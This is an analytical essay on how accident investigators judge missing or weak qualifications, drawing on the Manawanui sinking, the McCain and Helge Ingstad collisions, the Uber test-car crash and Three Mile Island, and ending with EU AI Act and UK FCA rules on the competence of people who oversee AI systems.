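The navy calls its endorsement for a particular ship a platform endorsement. The court describes it as building on an officer's earlier training and acknowledging that the officer is competent and understands that ship's systems, procedures and handling. It resembles a pilot's type rating. The navy particularly needs such an endorsement because its ships have little in common. In the New Zealand Defence Force's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025), the Chief of Navy said that sailors constantly have to adapt to new procedures when they change ships.

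The navigation manual required the commanding officer to hold a command platform endorsement, and the court considered that the supervisor needed one too. Neither had one. The table gives the court's findings on four of the officers who were on the bridge before or just after the ship struck.

| Officer | Joined the ship | Platform endorsement | Training for this ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commanding officer | December 2022 | None | Deficient, in the court's view |
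| Supervisor | June 2023 | None | Had not completed all the thruster courses |
| Officer in charge of the ship | May 2024 | Held one, but was not eligible for it | Had not completed the required courses |
| Officer who came up with the commanding officer | July 2024, after earlier service aboard | Held one | Had completed a thruster course |

The third row matters most for the argument about certificates. On paper, the officer in charge was better qualified for this ship than either of the people above him. But the court decided that he was not eligible for his endorsement, because he had not done the required courses. A check that evening of who on the bridge held an endorsement would have flagged the two people above him and missed him.

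The court attributed the uneven training to the lack of an authoritative document setting out the minimum qualifications and experience for the ship. Nobody had completed one since the ship was first released for operations. Officers' training presumably depended on when they joined and what courses were available.

The senior surveyor, who was responsible for planning the survey, was also not properly qualified for her role, which she was filling for the first time. Her team had weeks of notice but produced no written plan. The navy's survey manual had a chapter on planning such a task, but it was empty. Even so, the court thought a complete chapter might not have changed the outcome, since the surveyor lacked the qualifications and experience for the job. The court also found no evidence that the navy had ever approved the ship for survey work.

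Nine days before the accident, the crew passed a formal assessment with a rating of "safe", according to the New Zealand Defence Force's (2025) reply to an information request. Trainers set the crew two exercises in harbour, a small fire and a toxic gas leak, each with a casualty. This replaced a fuller check, which was skipped at the ship's request. The assessment was recent, recorded and based on written definitions of "safe" and "unsafe", but neither exercise tested whether the officers on the bridge could respond to a ship that would not turn.

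The same reply mentions eight waivers or exemptions for members of the crew. According to the court, three were medical, five concerned individual readiness requirements, and none contributed to the grounding. None of the eight seems to have covered the missing endorsements. If none did, nobody had formally decided to accept the risk of sailing without the endorsements.

Readers of the public report cannot check some of this. The court identified witnesses by number and added their roles where readers needed them, but the navy blacked out most of the officers' roles before publication. It also removed some of the competing evidence about the cause and two whole paragraphs that follow the court's conclusion on training. The footnotes to those paragraphs refer to the senior surveyor's interview.

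### Judging experience without a standard

The court also had to decide whether these officers had enough experience. When asked, a navy witness, whose role is blacked out, could not offer an objective framework for assessing it. Another witness produced a summary of the crew's competencies, which gave the length of each person's current posting, the total days they had ever been posted to the ship, and the share of the position's competencies they held. The court could not establish whether the navy's personnel and training organisation used the summary.

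The summary may not have helped much. Days posted to a ship, like flying hours in a logbook, are a poor guide to performance. Sackett and colleagues found that time in a job predicts performance barely better than chance. The percentage could also mislead, because an officer with nine competencies out of ten would look well prepared even if the missing one was handling the thrusters.

The court considered only the people with overall responsibility for navigation or for the survey, and judged them against the task the ship was doing that evening. The senior surveyor, for example, had taken part in a survey from the same ship in Tonga in 2023, but the court found her experience insufficient because it was looking for experience in planning and running this kind of survey.

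This seems the right way to look at experience, and it follows HSE's principle that competence is specific to a job. But the court chose its own standard knowing that the ship had sunk, and another panel might have chosen a different one. The court did publish much of its reasoning, which is more than a manager usually does after an informal judgement, so critics can dispute it.

### Why training was only a contributing factor

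The court sorted causes into three groups, using a scheme designed for aircraft accidents. A direct cause is one that had to be present for the accident to happen. A contributing factor made the accident more likely, and an aggravating factor made the outcome worse. The court decided against looking for a single root cause because that might have led it to focus too narrowly on one or two causes in a complex system.

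It found three direct causes:

- The ship was heading towards land.
- The crew lost track of the fact that the autopilot was on, and tried to steer with controls that worked only when it was off.
- They wrongly concluded that they had lost control of the thrusters, and then did not follow the card for that failure.

Training and experience went into the second group, along with 11 other factors, including supervision, haste, leadership and risk management.

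The court made every finding on the balance of probabilities, the civil standard of proof, which meant it had to think a statement more likely true than not. This standard applies differently to contributing factors and direct causes. In an invented example, 3 in every 1,000 turns like this one end on a reef when the officers have gaps in their training, and 2 in every 1,000 when they do not. The gaps make an accident more likely, so they are a contributing factor. But two of the three accidents would have happened anyway, so the chance that better training would have prevented any particular accident is one in three, which is too low for the gaps to be a direct cause.

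On these assumptions, a court could call a gap in training a direct cause, on the balance of probabilities, only if it more than doubled the risk. The calculation also assumes that training never causes an accident. Nobody has real figures like these for survey ships near reefs, and the court did not attempt the calculation.

The inquiry described direct causes as the "triggers on the day", and an officer's training ends long before then. Timing must have largely decided which causes counted as direct, because the definition alone would include many more. For example, the ship would not have hit the reef if headquarters had not ordered a survey beside it, yet that order is not listed as a direct cause. The label "contributing" therefore doesn't mean that training was a minor factor. It mostly reflects when the training took place and how hard it is to prove what better-trained people would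 have done.

The court concluded that several people's deficiencies in training for the ship and in planning surveys had together contributed to the grounding. It did not conclude that the commanding officer's missing endorsement had contributed by itself.

### Missing skill or a missing check?

News reports differed on what the missing endorsement meant. RNZ's *Crew on Manawanui during sinking were under-trained, ship not up to task* (2025) described the commanding officer and crew as under-trained. Schuler's *Loss of New Zealand Navy Ship Linked to Training Deficiencies, Autopilot Confusion* (2025) stressed that the commanding officer had not met a requirement in the manual. The court's list allows both readings, because it includes gaps in endorsements under training and experience, and the failure to complete the endorsement process under violations of the rules.

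The evidence of missing skill is strongest for the supervisor. The court found that the supervisor did not understand how the ship worked well enough to supervise the officer in charge effectively. This finding is about ability, so it would stand even if a signed endorsement had been found. The recording supports it, since the supervisor proposed other ways to turn without questioning why the first had failed. Nobody had properly defined the supervisor's role either, although people generally understood it to include overseeing the survey's safety.

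The evidence is weaker for the commanding officer. She had commanded the ship for 22 months and had carried out surveys in it before. An endorsement acknowledges existing competence, so she could have been competent without one. She was also on the bridge for only 39 seconds before the ship struck, barely long enough to hear what was happening. The court found deficiencies in her training for the ship, but the missing endorsement by itself mainly shows that nobody had made sure she was ready for this ship, or had stopped her from taking command until someone did.

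The ten minutes after the impact suggest that an endorsement might not have been enough. The officer who had come up with her held one and had completed a thruster course, and a second endorsed officer took over the thruster controls, but nobody thought of the autopilot until 18:27. They were working in very bad conditions, on a ship that was pounding on a reef, and the officer with the thruster course was also busy with other tasks, such as looking for obstructions astern.

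Lack of knowledge is not a very convincing explanation for the original mistake either. The same officer had been in charge for two turns under manual control in the 11 minutes before the failed one, so he surely knew that the autopilot had to be off. He lost track of the fact that it was on. It had been on for less than two minutes, so hours of quiet monitoring cannot explain the lapse. He told the court that a question from the supervisor had distracted him. The court thought the question should not have distracted him, but added that the supervisor could have picked a better moment to ask it, so close to danger.

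A written examination would probably not have caught this, because he would very likely have known how to turn the ship with the autopilot on. Repeated practice at thruster failures might have helped much more. An officer who habitually switches to manual control whenever the steering goes wrong does not have to remember which mode the ship is in. This is the most plausible way the missing training mattered, but it depends on the courses having drilled that switch until it became a habit.

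A single wreck cannot show whether officers without endorsements run more ships aground. That would take a comparison with other ships, which nobody has published. During its inquiry, the court asked the navy to check whether officers in key posts on its other ships held their endorsements. The missing endorsement on Manawanui would be a much weaker clue to the cause if many of those officers had sailed for years without one and without trouble, but it would look more serious if nearly all of them held one.

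### What the court recommended

The court recommended that the navy review its whole process for making sure it posts only people with suitable qualifications and experience (SQEP). It said the navy should set minimum qualifications and experience for every position on a ship, and check each person's record against those minimums before posting them. Each qualification should have a syllabus, assessment criteria and rules for keeping it current. The navy should keep the original documents that prove each qualification, and a ship's commanding officer should be able to look up everyone's training. Anyone already in post without the right qualifications should have a plan for gaining them.

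A check before posting should have stopped the navy from sending the commanding officer and the supervisor to the ship without endorsements, or at least forced it to arrange the endorsements. The check would have missed the officer in charge if the person doing it had only ticked off his endorsement. Only the rule about original documents would have exposed him, because somebody would have looked for the course certificates and not found them. That rule is perhaps the most useful item on the list.

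The court also recommended reviewing who may waive these requirements and how they should manage the risk. Witnesses described "hollowness", meaning unfilled posts throughout the navy, and the ship had reported 20 personnel deficiencies in a crew of 45. With shortages like these, enforcing the minimums strictly would keep some ships in harbour, but granting a waiver whenever a ship is short of people would make the minimums mean very little. If waivers are recorded, investigators can at least see who took the risk and what they knew.

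The Chief of Navy accepted all the recommendations in full on 1 April 2025, as the New Zealand Defence Force's *Assembling Authority Comments* (2026) record. Two weeks later the navy issued a directive, which the Defence Force released with its reply, setting out the qualifications for each role in surveys from small boats. Anyone who authorises such a survey must now have completed training for that role. There was no formal course yet, according to a footnote, so the navy's lead hydrographer had decided for the time being what the training should achieve.

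None of the published recommendations concerns the design of the controls. An engineer who thinks safety should depend less on the operator would surely have started with the design. The officer tried to steer with the thruster controls for about three minutes, asking for more and more power, while the autopilot stayed on. A system that handed over control after repeated use of the levers, or gave an unmistakable warning that his commands were having no effect because the autopilot was on, might have saved the ship no matter who was on watch. Someone could also knock a lever and switch off the autopilot of such a system by accident. But the court's remedies would all still rely on the next officer remembering to turn the autopilot off.

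Because the court of inquiry could not find anyone guilty, it suggested separate disciplinary investigations, and the navy blacked out the possible offences, as Newsday reported. The threshold for suggesting an investigation was low. Three officers were charged in March 2026, and the commanding officer has denied hers. The charges are allegations, and the inquiry's findings do not settle them, because a court martial requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, a much higher standard than the inquiry used.

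## How other investigations treat missing, informal and valid qualifications

On Manawanui, there were gaps in both training and paperwork, so it is hard to say how much either mattered. Investigators of four other accidents dealt with people whose formal qualifications were quite different.

| Accident | Basis for letting the person do the job | What the investigators made of it |
|---|---|---|
| USS John S. McCain, 2017 | Signed qualification cards, some with little practice on this ship behind them | Poor knowledge of the controls helped cause the collision |
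| Helge Ingstad, 2018 | Clearance by the navy, earlier than in the past | Inexperience was one of several weaknesses in the organisation |
| Uber test car, 2018 | Three weeks' training, two tests and a mentor's approval | Training was not a factor, but poor oversight was |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Federal operator's licences | The training behind the licences made the accident worse |

### A signed card on the John S. McCain

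Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the American destroyer John S. McCain turned into the path of the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait. Ten of the destroyer's sailors died. The US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* trace the turn to a change at the ship's control console. The captain saw the helmsman struggling to steer and adjust the speed at once, so he ordered the sailor in the next seat, the lee helmsman, to take over the throttles. The crew unknowingly moved the steering to the lee helmsman's station as well. The helmsman found his controls did nothing and reported he had lost steering.

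Nothing had broken, but the transfer had centred the rudder, which the helmsman had been holding slightly to the right, so the ship began to swing left. When the captain slowed the ship, the lee helmsman reduced the speed of only one propeller shaft. The other kept its old speed for another 68 seconds, which turned the ship further left. The crew regained control from a station near the stern about three minutes after the helmsman's report, too late to avoid the tanker. As on Manawanui, people who could not turn the ship concluded that the equipment had failed, when it was only set differently from how they thought.

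Marine Corps Times' *Sailors driving the McCain were not qualified to be on watch* (2017) reported that three of the people on the McCain's bridge, including the lee helmsman, were on loan from the cruiser Antietam while it was under repair. The navy found "significant differences" between the two ships' steering controls, according to KPBS (2017).

Despite that headline, the borrowed sailors had qualifications on paper. Soule's *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, a blog post summarising the official reports, says the captain signed the lee helmsman's qualification card shortly after he came aboard. The captain signed the card of another borrowed sailor, the boatswain's mate of the watch, on the day the man arrived, before he had used this ship's bridge equipment at sea. The boatswain's mate was one of the two people involved in moving the controls.

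The cards belong to a navy-wide scheme with written criteria. A sailor has to complete a list of tasks for each job, and a qualified person certifies each task. But ships may adapt the list, and McCain's version did not require sailors to show they could transfer steering or engine control between stations. A sailor could honestly have completed every task without learning the operation that went wrong.

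Asking others on the ship about the lee helmsman might not have exposed the problem either. The senior officer responsible for training standards on the bridge equipment did not understand the procedure for transferring steering from one bridge station to another, and the ship's written instructions did not explain it. A colleague who vouched for the lee helmsman would have been judging him on a procedure that few people aboard seem to have understood.

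The crew's response to the failure is the clearest evidence that they lacked knowledge. The first step of the emergency procedure was to press an override button. Soule reports that the helmsman did not press it because he wrongly thought it would transfer steering to the stern. The officer of the deck, who was in charge of the watch and had been qualified for three weeks, told him to go on to the next step because she misunderstood which mode the system was in.

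The US Navy listed insufficient knowledge of the steering and propulsion controls as one of three causes of the USS John S McCain collision, along with losing track of the situation and breaking the international rules for avoiding collisions. In another statement, it said that nobody on the bridge, including the captain and his deputy, had proper training in using the console during a steering failure. Singapore's investigators also thought the crew probably lacked the necessary knowledge because of inadequate training and familiarisation, according to Naval Today's *‘Sudden turn’ of USS John S McCain caused fatal collision*.

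The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined the equipment more closely. One of its findings, reprinted in PassageMaker, is that the design of the touch-screen controls made the crew's errors more likely. Soule adds that the crew normally ran the system in a backup mode that let one station take control without the other's agreement. The computer-assisted mode, which the manual treated as normal, would have required two people to act. That requirement might have prevented the accidental transfer, no matter how poorly the sailors knew the console.

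Better-qualified people were also available. The navy has a special team for narrow channels, with extra training in navigation and ship handling. The captain had scheduled it for 06:00, rejecting advice to call it earlier, but the ship entered the busy channel at 05:20. The Maritime Executive reported that the navy thought a collision would have been unlikely if he had called the team in good time. The skill of the people at the controls therefore depended partly on the captain's scheduling, and checking their individual cards would not have revealed that problem.

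### Earlier clearance on the Helge Ingstad

In the early hours of 8 November 2018, the Norwegian frigate Helge Ingstad collided with the tanker Sola TS near an oil terminal north of Bergen. Everyone survived, but the frigate later sank. The frigate's bridge officers had mistaken the tanker's lights for a stationary object near the terminal.

Norway's accident investigators found in 2019 that the navy had been clearing officers to serve as officer of the watch sooner than it used to. These officers had less experience when they took on the job and had spent less time in it. The investigators attributed this to the clearance process, the way officers' careers progressed and a shortage of qualified navigators.

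This case is the closest of the four to a manager's judgement that someone is ready. It also shows how staffing pressure can shift such a judgement without anyone deciding to lower the standard. A navy short of navigators, like a hospital short of doctors, has a reason to judge each new officer ready a little sooner than the last. Each clearance may look reasonable compared with the previous one, and the drift is noticeable only when someone compares officers cleared several years apart.

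Early clearance also meant that inexperienced officers of the watch had to train the next group while keeping watch themselves. On the night of the collision, trainees were filling two roles on the bridge. The frigates were also designed for small crews, which left fewer people to notice a mistake and so required more skill from each of them.

One officer's inexperience was only part of the investigators' explanation for the accident. They also criticised teamwork on the bridge, and the tanker had left the terminal with bright deck lights on, which made its navigation lights harder to see. Their finding about clearance concerns how the navy trained and cleared its officers, and it would also apply to many who never had an accident.

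### A trained operator in Uber's test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat, who was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, had a television show streaming on her phone.

Uber had trained and assessed the operator before she supervised the automated car. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes at least three weeks of training, with a written test and a driving test. Trainees practised on a closed course with motorised dummies simulating pedestrians, including people crossing away from a marked crossing. A mentor then accompanied them on public roads and decided whether they were ready.

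Since her training, she had completed this route 73 times with the car driving itself. Nobody had reprimanded her, no colleague had reported her, and she had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. An examiner, a mentor and her managers had therefore all approved of her. But the award was based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, which could all be judged without checking where she looked while the car was driving.

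The operator's clean record over 73 trips was also weak evidence that she was attentive, because an inattentive operator would probably have had one too. Uber's cars had covered this route about 50,000 times before the crash. If an emergency this serious arises once in 50,000 trips, an operator has about a 1 in 700 chance of meeting one in 73 trips.

The operator spent 34% of the half-hour that the car was moving on public roads before the crash looking down towards where she had put her phone. The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The software never recognised her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a marked crossing. The operator looked up about one second before impact. Investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding, and could probably have avoided the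 crash or made it less severe.

The NTSB ruled out the operator's licensing, driving experience and knowledge of the automated system as factors in the Uber crash. It named their failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber contributed to the crash through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency.

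The operator's training had covered this hazard, but on the closed course she knew that a dummy might step out. Her test results showed what she could do when she was trying, but not how she would act on an ordinary evening like the one of the crash. Uber could have checked this with the camera that faced her in the car, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. About five months before the crash, the company had also stopped sending a second person in each car, who might have seen the danger or objected to her using the phone.

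The report treats her long distraction as a typical effect of complacency, which is generous given that she was watching television at the wheel. It also calls one of her longest looks away, 26.5 seconds on the first lap, deliberate. She might have broken the rule in any job, or months of watching a car drive itself might have made the rule seem pointless. In either case, more lessons on how the software worked would have done little to stop her, but a supervisor who watched an hour of video might have.

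The car's design gave the operator little help. Uber switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In an emergency that needed very hard braking, Uber's software delayed braking for one second, partly to give the operator time to take over. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements with its own system switched on. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

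### Valid licences at Three Mile Island

At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps stopped supplying water to the steam generators of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve correctly opened to reduce the pressure but then failed to close. A light on the control panel suggested that it had closed, because the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours.

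At Three Mile Island, the emergency cooling system started automatically, and the operators cut it back. One instrument suggested that the system was filling with water, and they had been trained never to let it fill completely. In fact the reactor was losing water, and much of its core melted. The operators made things worse by stepping in, whereas most discussions of supervisory control focus on operators who fail to do so. The Kemeny Commission, which President Carter appointed to investigate, concluded that the accident would have remained a minor incident if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

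On paper, the operators in the control room were well qualified. All of them held valid licences from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The company's training met the regulator's standards, and its candidates had scored above the national average in the licensing examinations.

The Kemeny Commission, which investigated the Three Mile Island accident, criticised the standards for qualifying operators. Training paid too little attention to serious accidents and to the principles of reactor safety. A candidate could fail the emergency procedures section of the examination and still pass on the average mark. The training simulator could not reproduce the accident's central feature, a fall in pressure while the water level appeared to rise, so even a conscientious trainee could not have practised for it there.

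The Commission called the operators' actions the main reason an incident became a serious accident. But it attributed those actions to their training, confusing procedures, the design of the control room and the failure to learn from earlier incidents, and placed little blame on the operators themselves. That seems fair, since they did roughly what a well-trained operator of the time would have done.

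Advocates of certification can reply that this was an argument for a better licence. Part 55 now addresses several of the criticisms through its job analysis and its checks that a plant's simulator behaves like the plant. But the old licence satisfied almost everyone until a fault exposed what it left out, and today's examinations could also leave something out.

### What a missing record can mean

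If investigators find no record that someone was qualified, the person may have lacked the skill, may have been skilled but never checked, or may have passed a proper check that nobody wrote down. These possibilities call for different remedies, because training helps an unskilled operator but adds little for a skilled one whose manager didn't record the check.

In the Uber case, managers were supposed to make random checks of the videos from inside the cars, but the company kept a record only when a check found a violation. The lack of a record for this operator could therefore mean either that nobody had checked her videos or that somebody had and found no violation.

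The NTSB had to use other evidence to determine whether anyone had checked the operator. Uber said the checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a violation, and nobody had reported her. Her supervisor did not mention having watched any of her videos. This evidence makes it very likely that nobody had checked her, but only the old videos could have shown how she behaved on earlier shifts.

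The table lists evidence that can separate the three meanings.

| Meaning of the missing record | Evidence that would support it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The person lacked the skill | Wrong beliefs about the equipment, or the same mistake in earlier work | Correct use of the same control shortly before |
| Nobody checked | No opportunity for a check between arrival and authorisation, or an assessor who cannot say what the check involved | Rosters or simulator logs that show a session took place |
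| Someone checked but did not write it down | Separate accounts from the assessor and the operator that agree on details | An assessor who did not know the task |

The most direct evidence of skill is what the person did and said. McCain's helmsman described the override button's function incorrectly to investigators, so he lacked knowledge regardless of what was on his card. On Manawanui, the officer had steered by hand through two turns just before the one that failed, which suggests he knew how. Investigators can also test people afterwards, but someone who has spent months thinking about an accident will probably know much more about the fault than they did on the day.

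Dates can show whether a check was possible. If a captain signs a sailor's card on the day the sailor comes aboard, the captain cannot have based the signature on watching him work on that ship. The captain might have relied on the sailor's record on his previous ship, which would be reasonable for skills that transfer between ships, such as keeping a lookout, but not for a console the sailor had never used.

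An unwritten check is the hardest to prove, because after an accident the assessor has a strong reason to remember having made one. Interviewers can ask the assessor and the operator separately what the check covered. If both recall that the operator had to deal with a failed level sensor, and a simulator log records a session that day, that is fairly convincing evidence that the check took place. Investigators should also find out whether the assessor could have recognised a wrong answer. The officer in charge of McCain's training standards could not have made a sound check of the transfer procedure, even if a form had been completed.

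Signed records need the same scrutiny. At Three Mile Island, examiners had tested the operators, but on the wrong things. On the McCain, the captain signed some qualification cards very early, and the list of tasks left out a vital one. An investigator who stopped after finding the certificate would have missed these problems. Another copy of *Sailors driving the McCain were not qualified to be on watch* quotes the navy's review of four accidents in its Japan-based fleet that year, which found that qualification for a job "did not translate to proficiency" in any of them.

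### When a gap becomes a contributing factor

A breach of a qualification or staffing rule does not necessarily contribute to an accident. The tanker that collided with the USS John S McCain is an example. *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), the official report by Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau, records that the tanker's master held the highest grade of deck officer's certificate and had about four years' experience in command, some of it in similarly busy waters. But his bridge had three people on it, two fewer than the company required in the Singapore Strait, and the ship was on autopilot when the procedures called for manual steering.

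In findings reprinted by PassageMaker, the NTSB confirmed that the tanker's bridge was undermanned. It also found that extra people would probably not have changed the outcome, because the master could not reasonably have recognised the emergency in time.

A gap in qualifications counts only if investigators can connect it to a particular mistake. The McCain's crew had not learned how to transfer control, so they transferred it wrongly and then misunderstood the result. At Three Mile Island, the operators cut back the cooling because of a rule they had learned in training. In Tempe, the mistake could not be connected to a gap in qualifications, because the operator knew how the car worked but was not looking at the road.

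Inexperience is less clearly connected to the accident in the Helge Ingstad case. More experience might have helped an officer realise that the lights were moving, but experienced officers also misread lights at night. Investigators can call inexperience a contributing factor without showing that an officer with two more years at sea would have recognised the tanker.

How prominently the gap features among the causes also depends on who is listing them. In its short statement on McCain, the US Navy blamed "complacency, over-confidence and lack of procedural compliance" first, and called poor knowledge of the console a major contributing factor. The outside investigators emphasized other causes, as the title of NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* shows. Both had much the same facts, but the navy was investigating itself. Complacency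 sounds like a fault of the people on the bridge, whereas a lack of oversight is a fault of the navy.

Even a single investigator may classify training failures differently. The cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground off Massachusetts in 1995 while its officers were relying on an automated navigation system. The NTSB included the cruise line's failure to train them on the system in the probable cause, and listed weak international training standards as a contributing factor. The line was more directly connected to the accident, since it chose the equipment and employed the officers. Stronger standards could have helped only by making the line, or others like it, train people better.

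The remedies that follow from these labels matter more than the labels themselves. After McCain, the NTSB recommended requiring sailors to demonstrate their skill with the controls, including transfers between all the stations on the bridge, which would close the gap in the cards. After Tempe, where the certificate had no comparable gap, Uber went back to two people in each car and installed a camera system. If the operator looks away for several seconds, the system sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor. Uber also expanded the training, including the material on what the automated system could and could not do, although investigators had ruled out a lack of such knowledge as a factor.

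### What accident reports leave out

Investigators start with an accident and work backwards. Because they know which decisions turned out badly, a weak qualification looks more alarming than it did at the time. McCain's captain preferred the backup mode, which removed a safeguard, and this looks reckless in the report. But Soule notes that other captains had told him they preferred it too and that it was common on similarly equipped ships, and most of those ships had no collision.

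A watch can make repeated mistakes without consequence, as the destroyer Fitzgerald's did before the ship collided with the container ship Crystal off Japan, two months before McCain's accident. The US Navy's timeline lists five occasions in the roughly 80 minutes after 23:50 when other ships came within three nautical miles and the watch did not tell the captain, as his orders required. The last time, at 01:08, the destroyer crossed another ship's bow at a distance of about 650 yards. The Crystal struck the Fitzgerald at 01:30, and seven sailors died. If the Crystal had sailed half an hour later, the watch would probably have ended without an accident, and everyone on it would have gained another night of apparently successful experience.

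According to the same timeline, a junior officer suggested slowing down eight minutes before the collision. The officer in charge rejected the suggestion, saying it would complicate the picture of the surrounding traffic. If the ships had been placed differently, slowing down could have been the mistake, and investigators would have criticised the officer in charge for taking a novice's advice. Anyone who knows the outcome, however, is likely to side with the junior officer.

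The Three Mile Island accident also followed a less serious incident. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a reactor of similar design in Ohio, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling, as the Three Mile Island operators later did. The Ohio reactor was running at low power, and someone closed a second valve in time to prevent damage. The incident gave the manufacturer a clear warning about how licensed operators would respond to this fault, but the warning did not reach the operators in Pennsylvania. If investigators had treated the Davis-Besse incident as seriously as the later accident, they might have found the weakness in the training two years earlier.

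Accident reports seldom mention people who performed well, whether they were certified or authorised on a colleague's word, because nobody investigates an uneventful shift. The reports therefore cannot give a failure rate for either method, since a rate requires the number of people who did the job as well as the number who failed.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 officers of the watch and suffers ten accidents. In six of them the officer had no record of qualification, and in four the officer had one. Someone who reads only the ten reports would conclude that missing records are dangerous. But everything depends on how many officers in the whole fleet have no record:

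| Officers without a record | Accident rate without a record | Accident rate with a record | Risk without a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 of 1,000 | 3.0% | 0.5% | Six times as high |
| 600 of 1,000 | 1.0% | 1.0% | The same |
| 900 of 1,000 | 0.7% | 4.0% | One-sixth as high |

The ten reports would read the same in every row. The navy's review of its four accidents in 2017 has this limitation, because it found the same weakness on all four ships but does not show how common that weakness was on ships that had no accidents.

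Even the correct accident rates could be misleading. A sensible captain gives the hardest watches to the officers he trusts most, who may also have the best records. Those officers would then have more accidents than their colleagues because they face more danger. A fair comparison would need officers who stood similar watches on similar ships and differed mainly in how they were authorised.

Accident reports are good at explaining how a particular authorisation failed. The McCain report shows that a card can omit a vital task, and the Tempe report shows that a well-trained operator can still look away from the road. One well-documented case can prove that such a failure is possible, but an organisation has to look at ordinary shifts to learn how often it happens. Uber's new cameras could have provided those numbers, because they record every long look away from the road whether or not a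 crash follows. The company could have counted how often operators who scored well in training stopped watching, and compared them with operators whose mentors thought highly of them.

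## Who may operate and oversee AI systems

Uber decided for itself who was fit to watch its test cars. The European Union has since passed a general law on people who watch AI systems in areas such as hiring, credit scoring and medicine. The law, called the AI Act, describes their work as human oversight. Anyone who does it is an overseer, meaning a person assigned to monitor another system and to stop, correct or report it. (An AI system can also be an overseer.)

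Many people who oversee AI systems review decisions regularly rather than wait at a console for an alarm. A bank employee who reviews a computer's loan decisions, for example, may check a hundred in a day. Her employer therefore has far more chances to find out how good she is than a chemical plant has with its operators.

### What European law requires

The AI Act has special rules for "high-risk" systems and divides the duties between the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it. If a bank buys a program that scores loan applications, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

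*Article 26*, the rule for deployers, which the European Commission publishes online, will require the bank to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that amendments taking effect that month had postponed the duties on high-risk systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others.

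The paragraph on oversight does not mention a certificate, an examination or a minimum period of experience, and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. The bank could choose someone who had passed a course, or someone whose past work an assessor had checked. It could perhaps even rely on a manager's informal judgement, since the paragraph does not require a written record of the choice. But the manager's trust would be a weak answer if an authority asked why the bank thought the person was competent.

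The Act lists competence and training separately, so a training record alone should not be enough. In this respect the rule resembles Britain's "suitably qualified and experienced person" (SQEP) standard. Companies have as much discretion in deciding what is "necessary" under the Act as they do in deciding who is "suitably" qualified under SQEP.

It is also useful for an overseer to have the authority to act. The junior officer on the Fitzgerald who suggested slowing down may have been right, but he could only suggest it. An overseer who has to ask permission to reverse a bad decision is in much the same position, however well she understands the system.

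Deployers that control a high-risk system's automatically generated logs must also keep them for at least six months. If the logs record the overseer's actions as well as the system's, an inspector may learn more about her from them than from her training record. If she had approved 4,000 decisions in a row, at three seconds each, the inspector would have good reason to doubt that she was overseeing the system.

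Article 14 describes the overseer's job in more detail. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) reprint it in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, a paper by a psychologist, an official of Germany's information-security agency and an AI researcher. The provider must supply the system in a way that lets overseers do the following, as far as is appropriate:

- Understand what the system can and cannot do, well enough to notice when it behaves abnormally.
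- Remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's answers.
- Interpret its output correctly.
- Decide not to use the system, or override or reverse what it produces.
- Stop it safely, with a button or something similar.

Article 14 applies these criteria to the product, although they read like criteria for a certificate. The provider must make good oversight possible, and Article 26 requires the deployer to find people capable of it. The Act is therefore closest to the view that the organisation and the designers should be responsible, and much further from the American reactor licence.

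Under this division, the software company can supply a clear manual and a working stop button, and the bank can appoint an intelligent employee and send her on a course, without anyone checking whether she can use the manual to catch a bad decision. The item on over-reliance is especially hard to satisfy usefully, because a person can understand automation bias and still accept a wrong answer when tired.

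Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. If each of them wrongly confirms one false match in five, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will let through one in 25. They will let through more if they both tend to misjudge the same blurred photographs. European or national law can remove the requirement for a second person in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match can do serious harm.

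### Financial firms in Britain

Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), has taken a less formal approach. Its *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, collects examples of good and poor practice from its supervision of firms and its work with industry. The paper includes 20 case studies and creates no new requirements, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's summary, *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026).

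The FCA expects senior managers to understand a model well enough to oversee and challenge its use in their part of the business, but they do not need to know every technical detail. It expects compliance, risk and audit staff to have the expertise to challenge how the firm uses AI and the authority to intervene. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), which reports these expectations, adds that some of these staff may need more training.

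This is a little more helpful than Article 26, because a firm can see that its head of lending and its auditor need different knowledge. But the firm still has to decide how much knowledge is enough. A head of lending who has sat through a presentation by the software company may sincerely believe she understands the model. The firm would have better evidence if it asked her to describe a loan application that the model would probably get wrong, then ran the application through the model to see if she was right.

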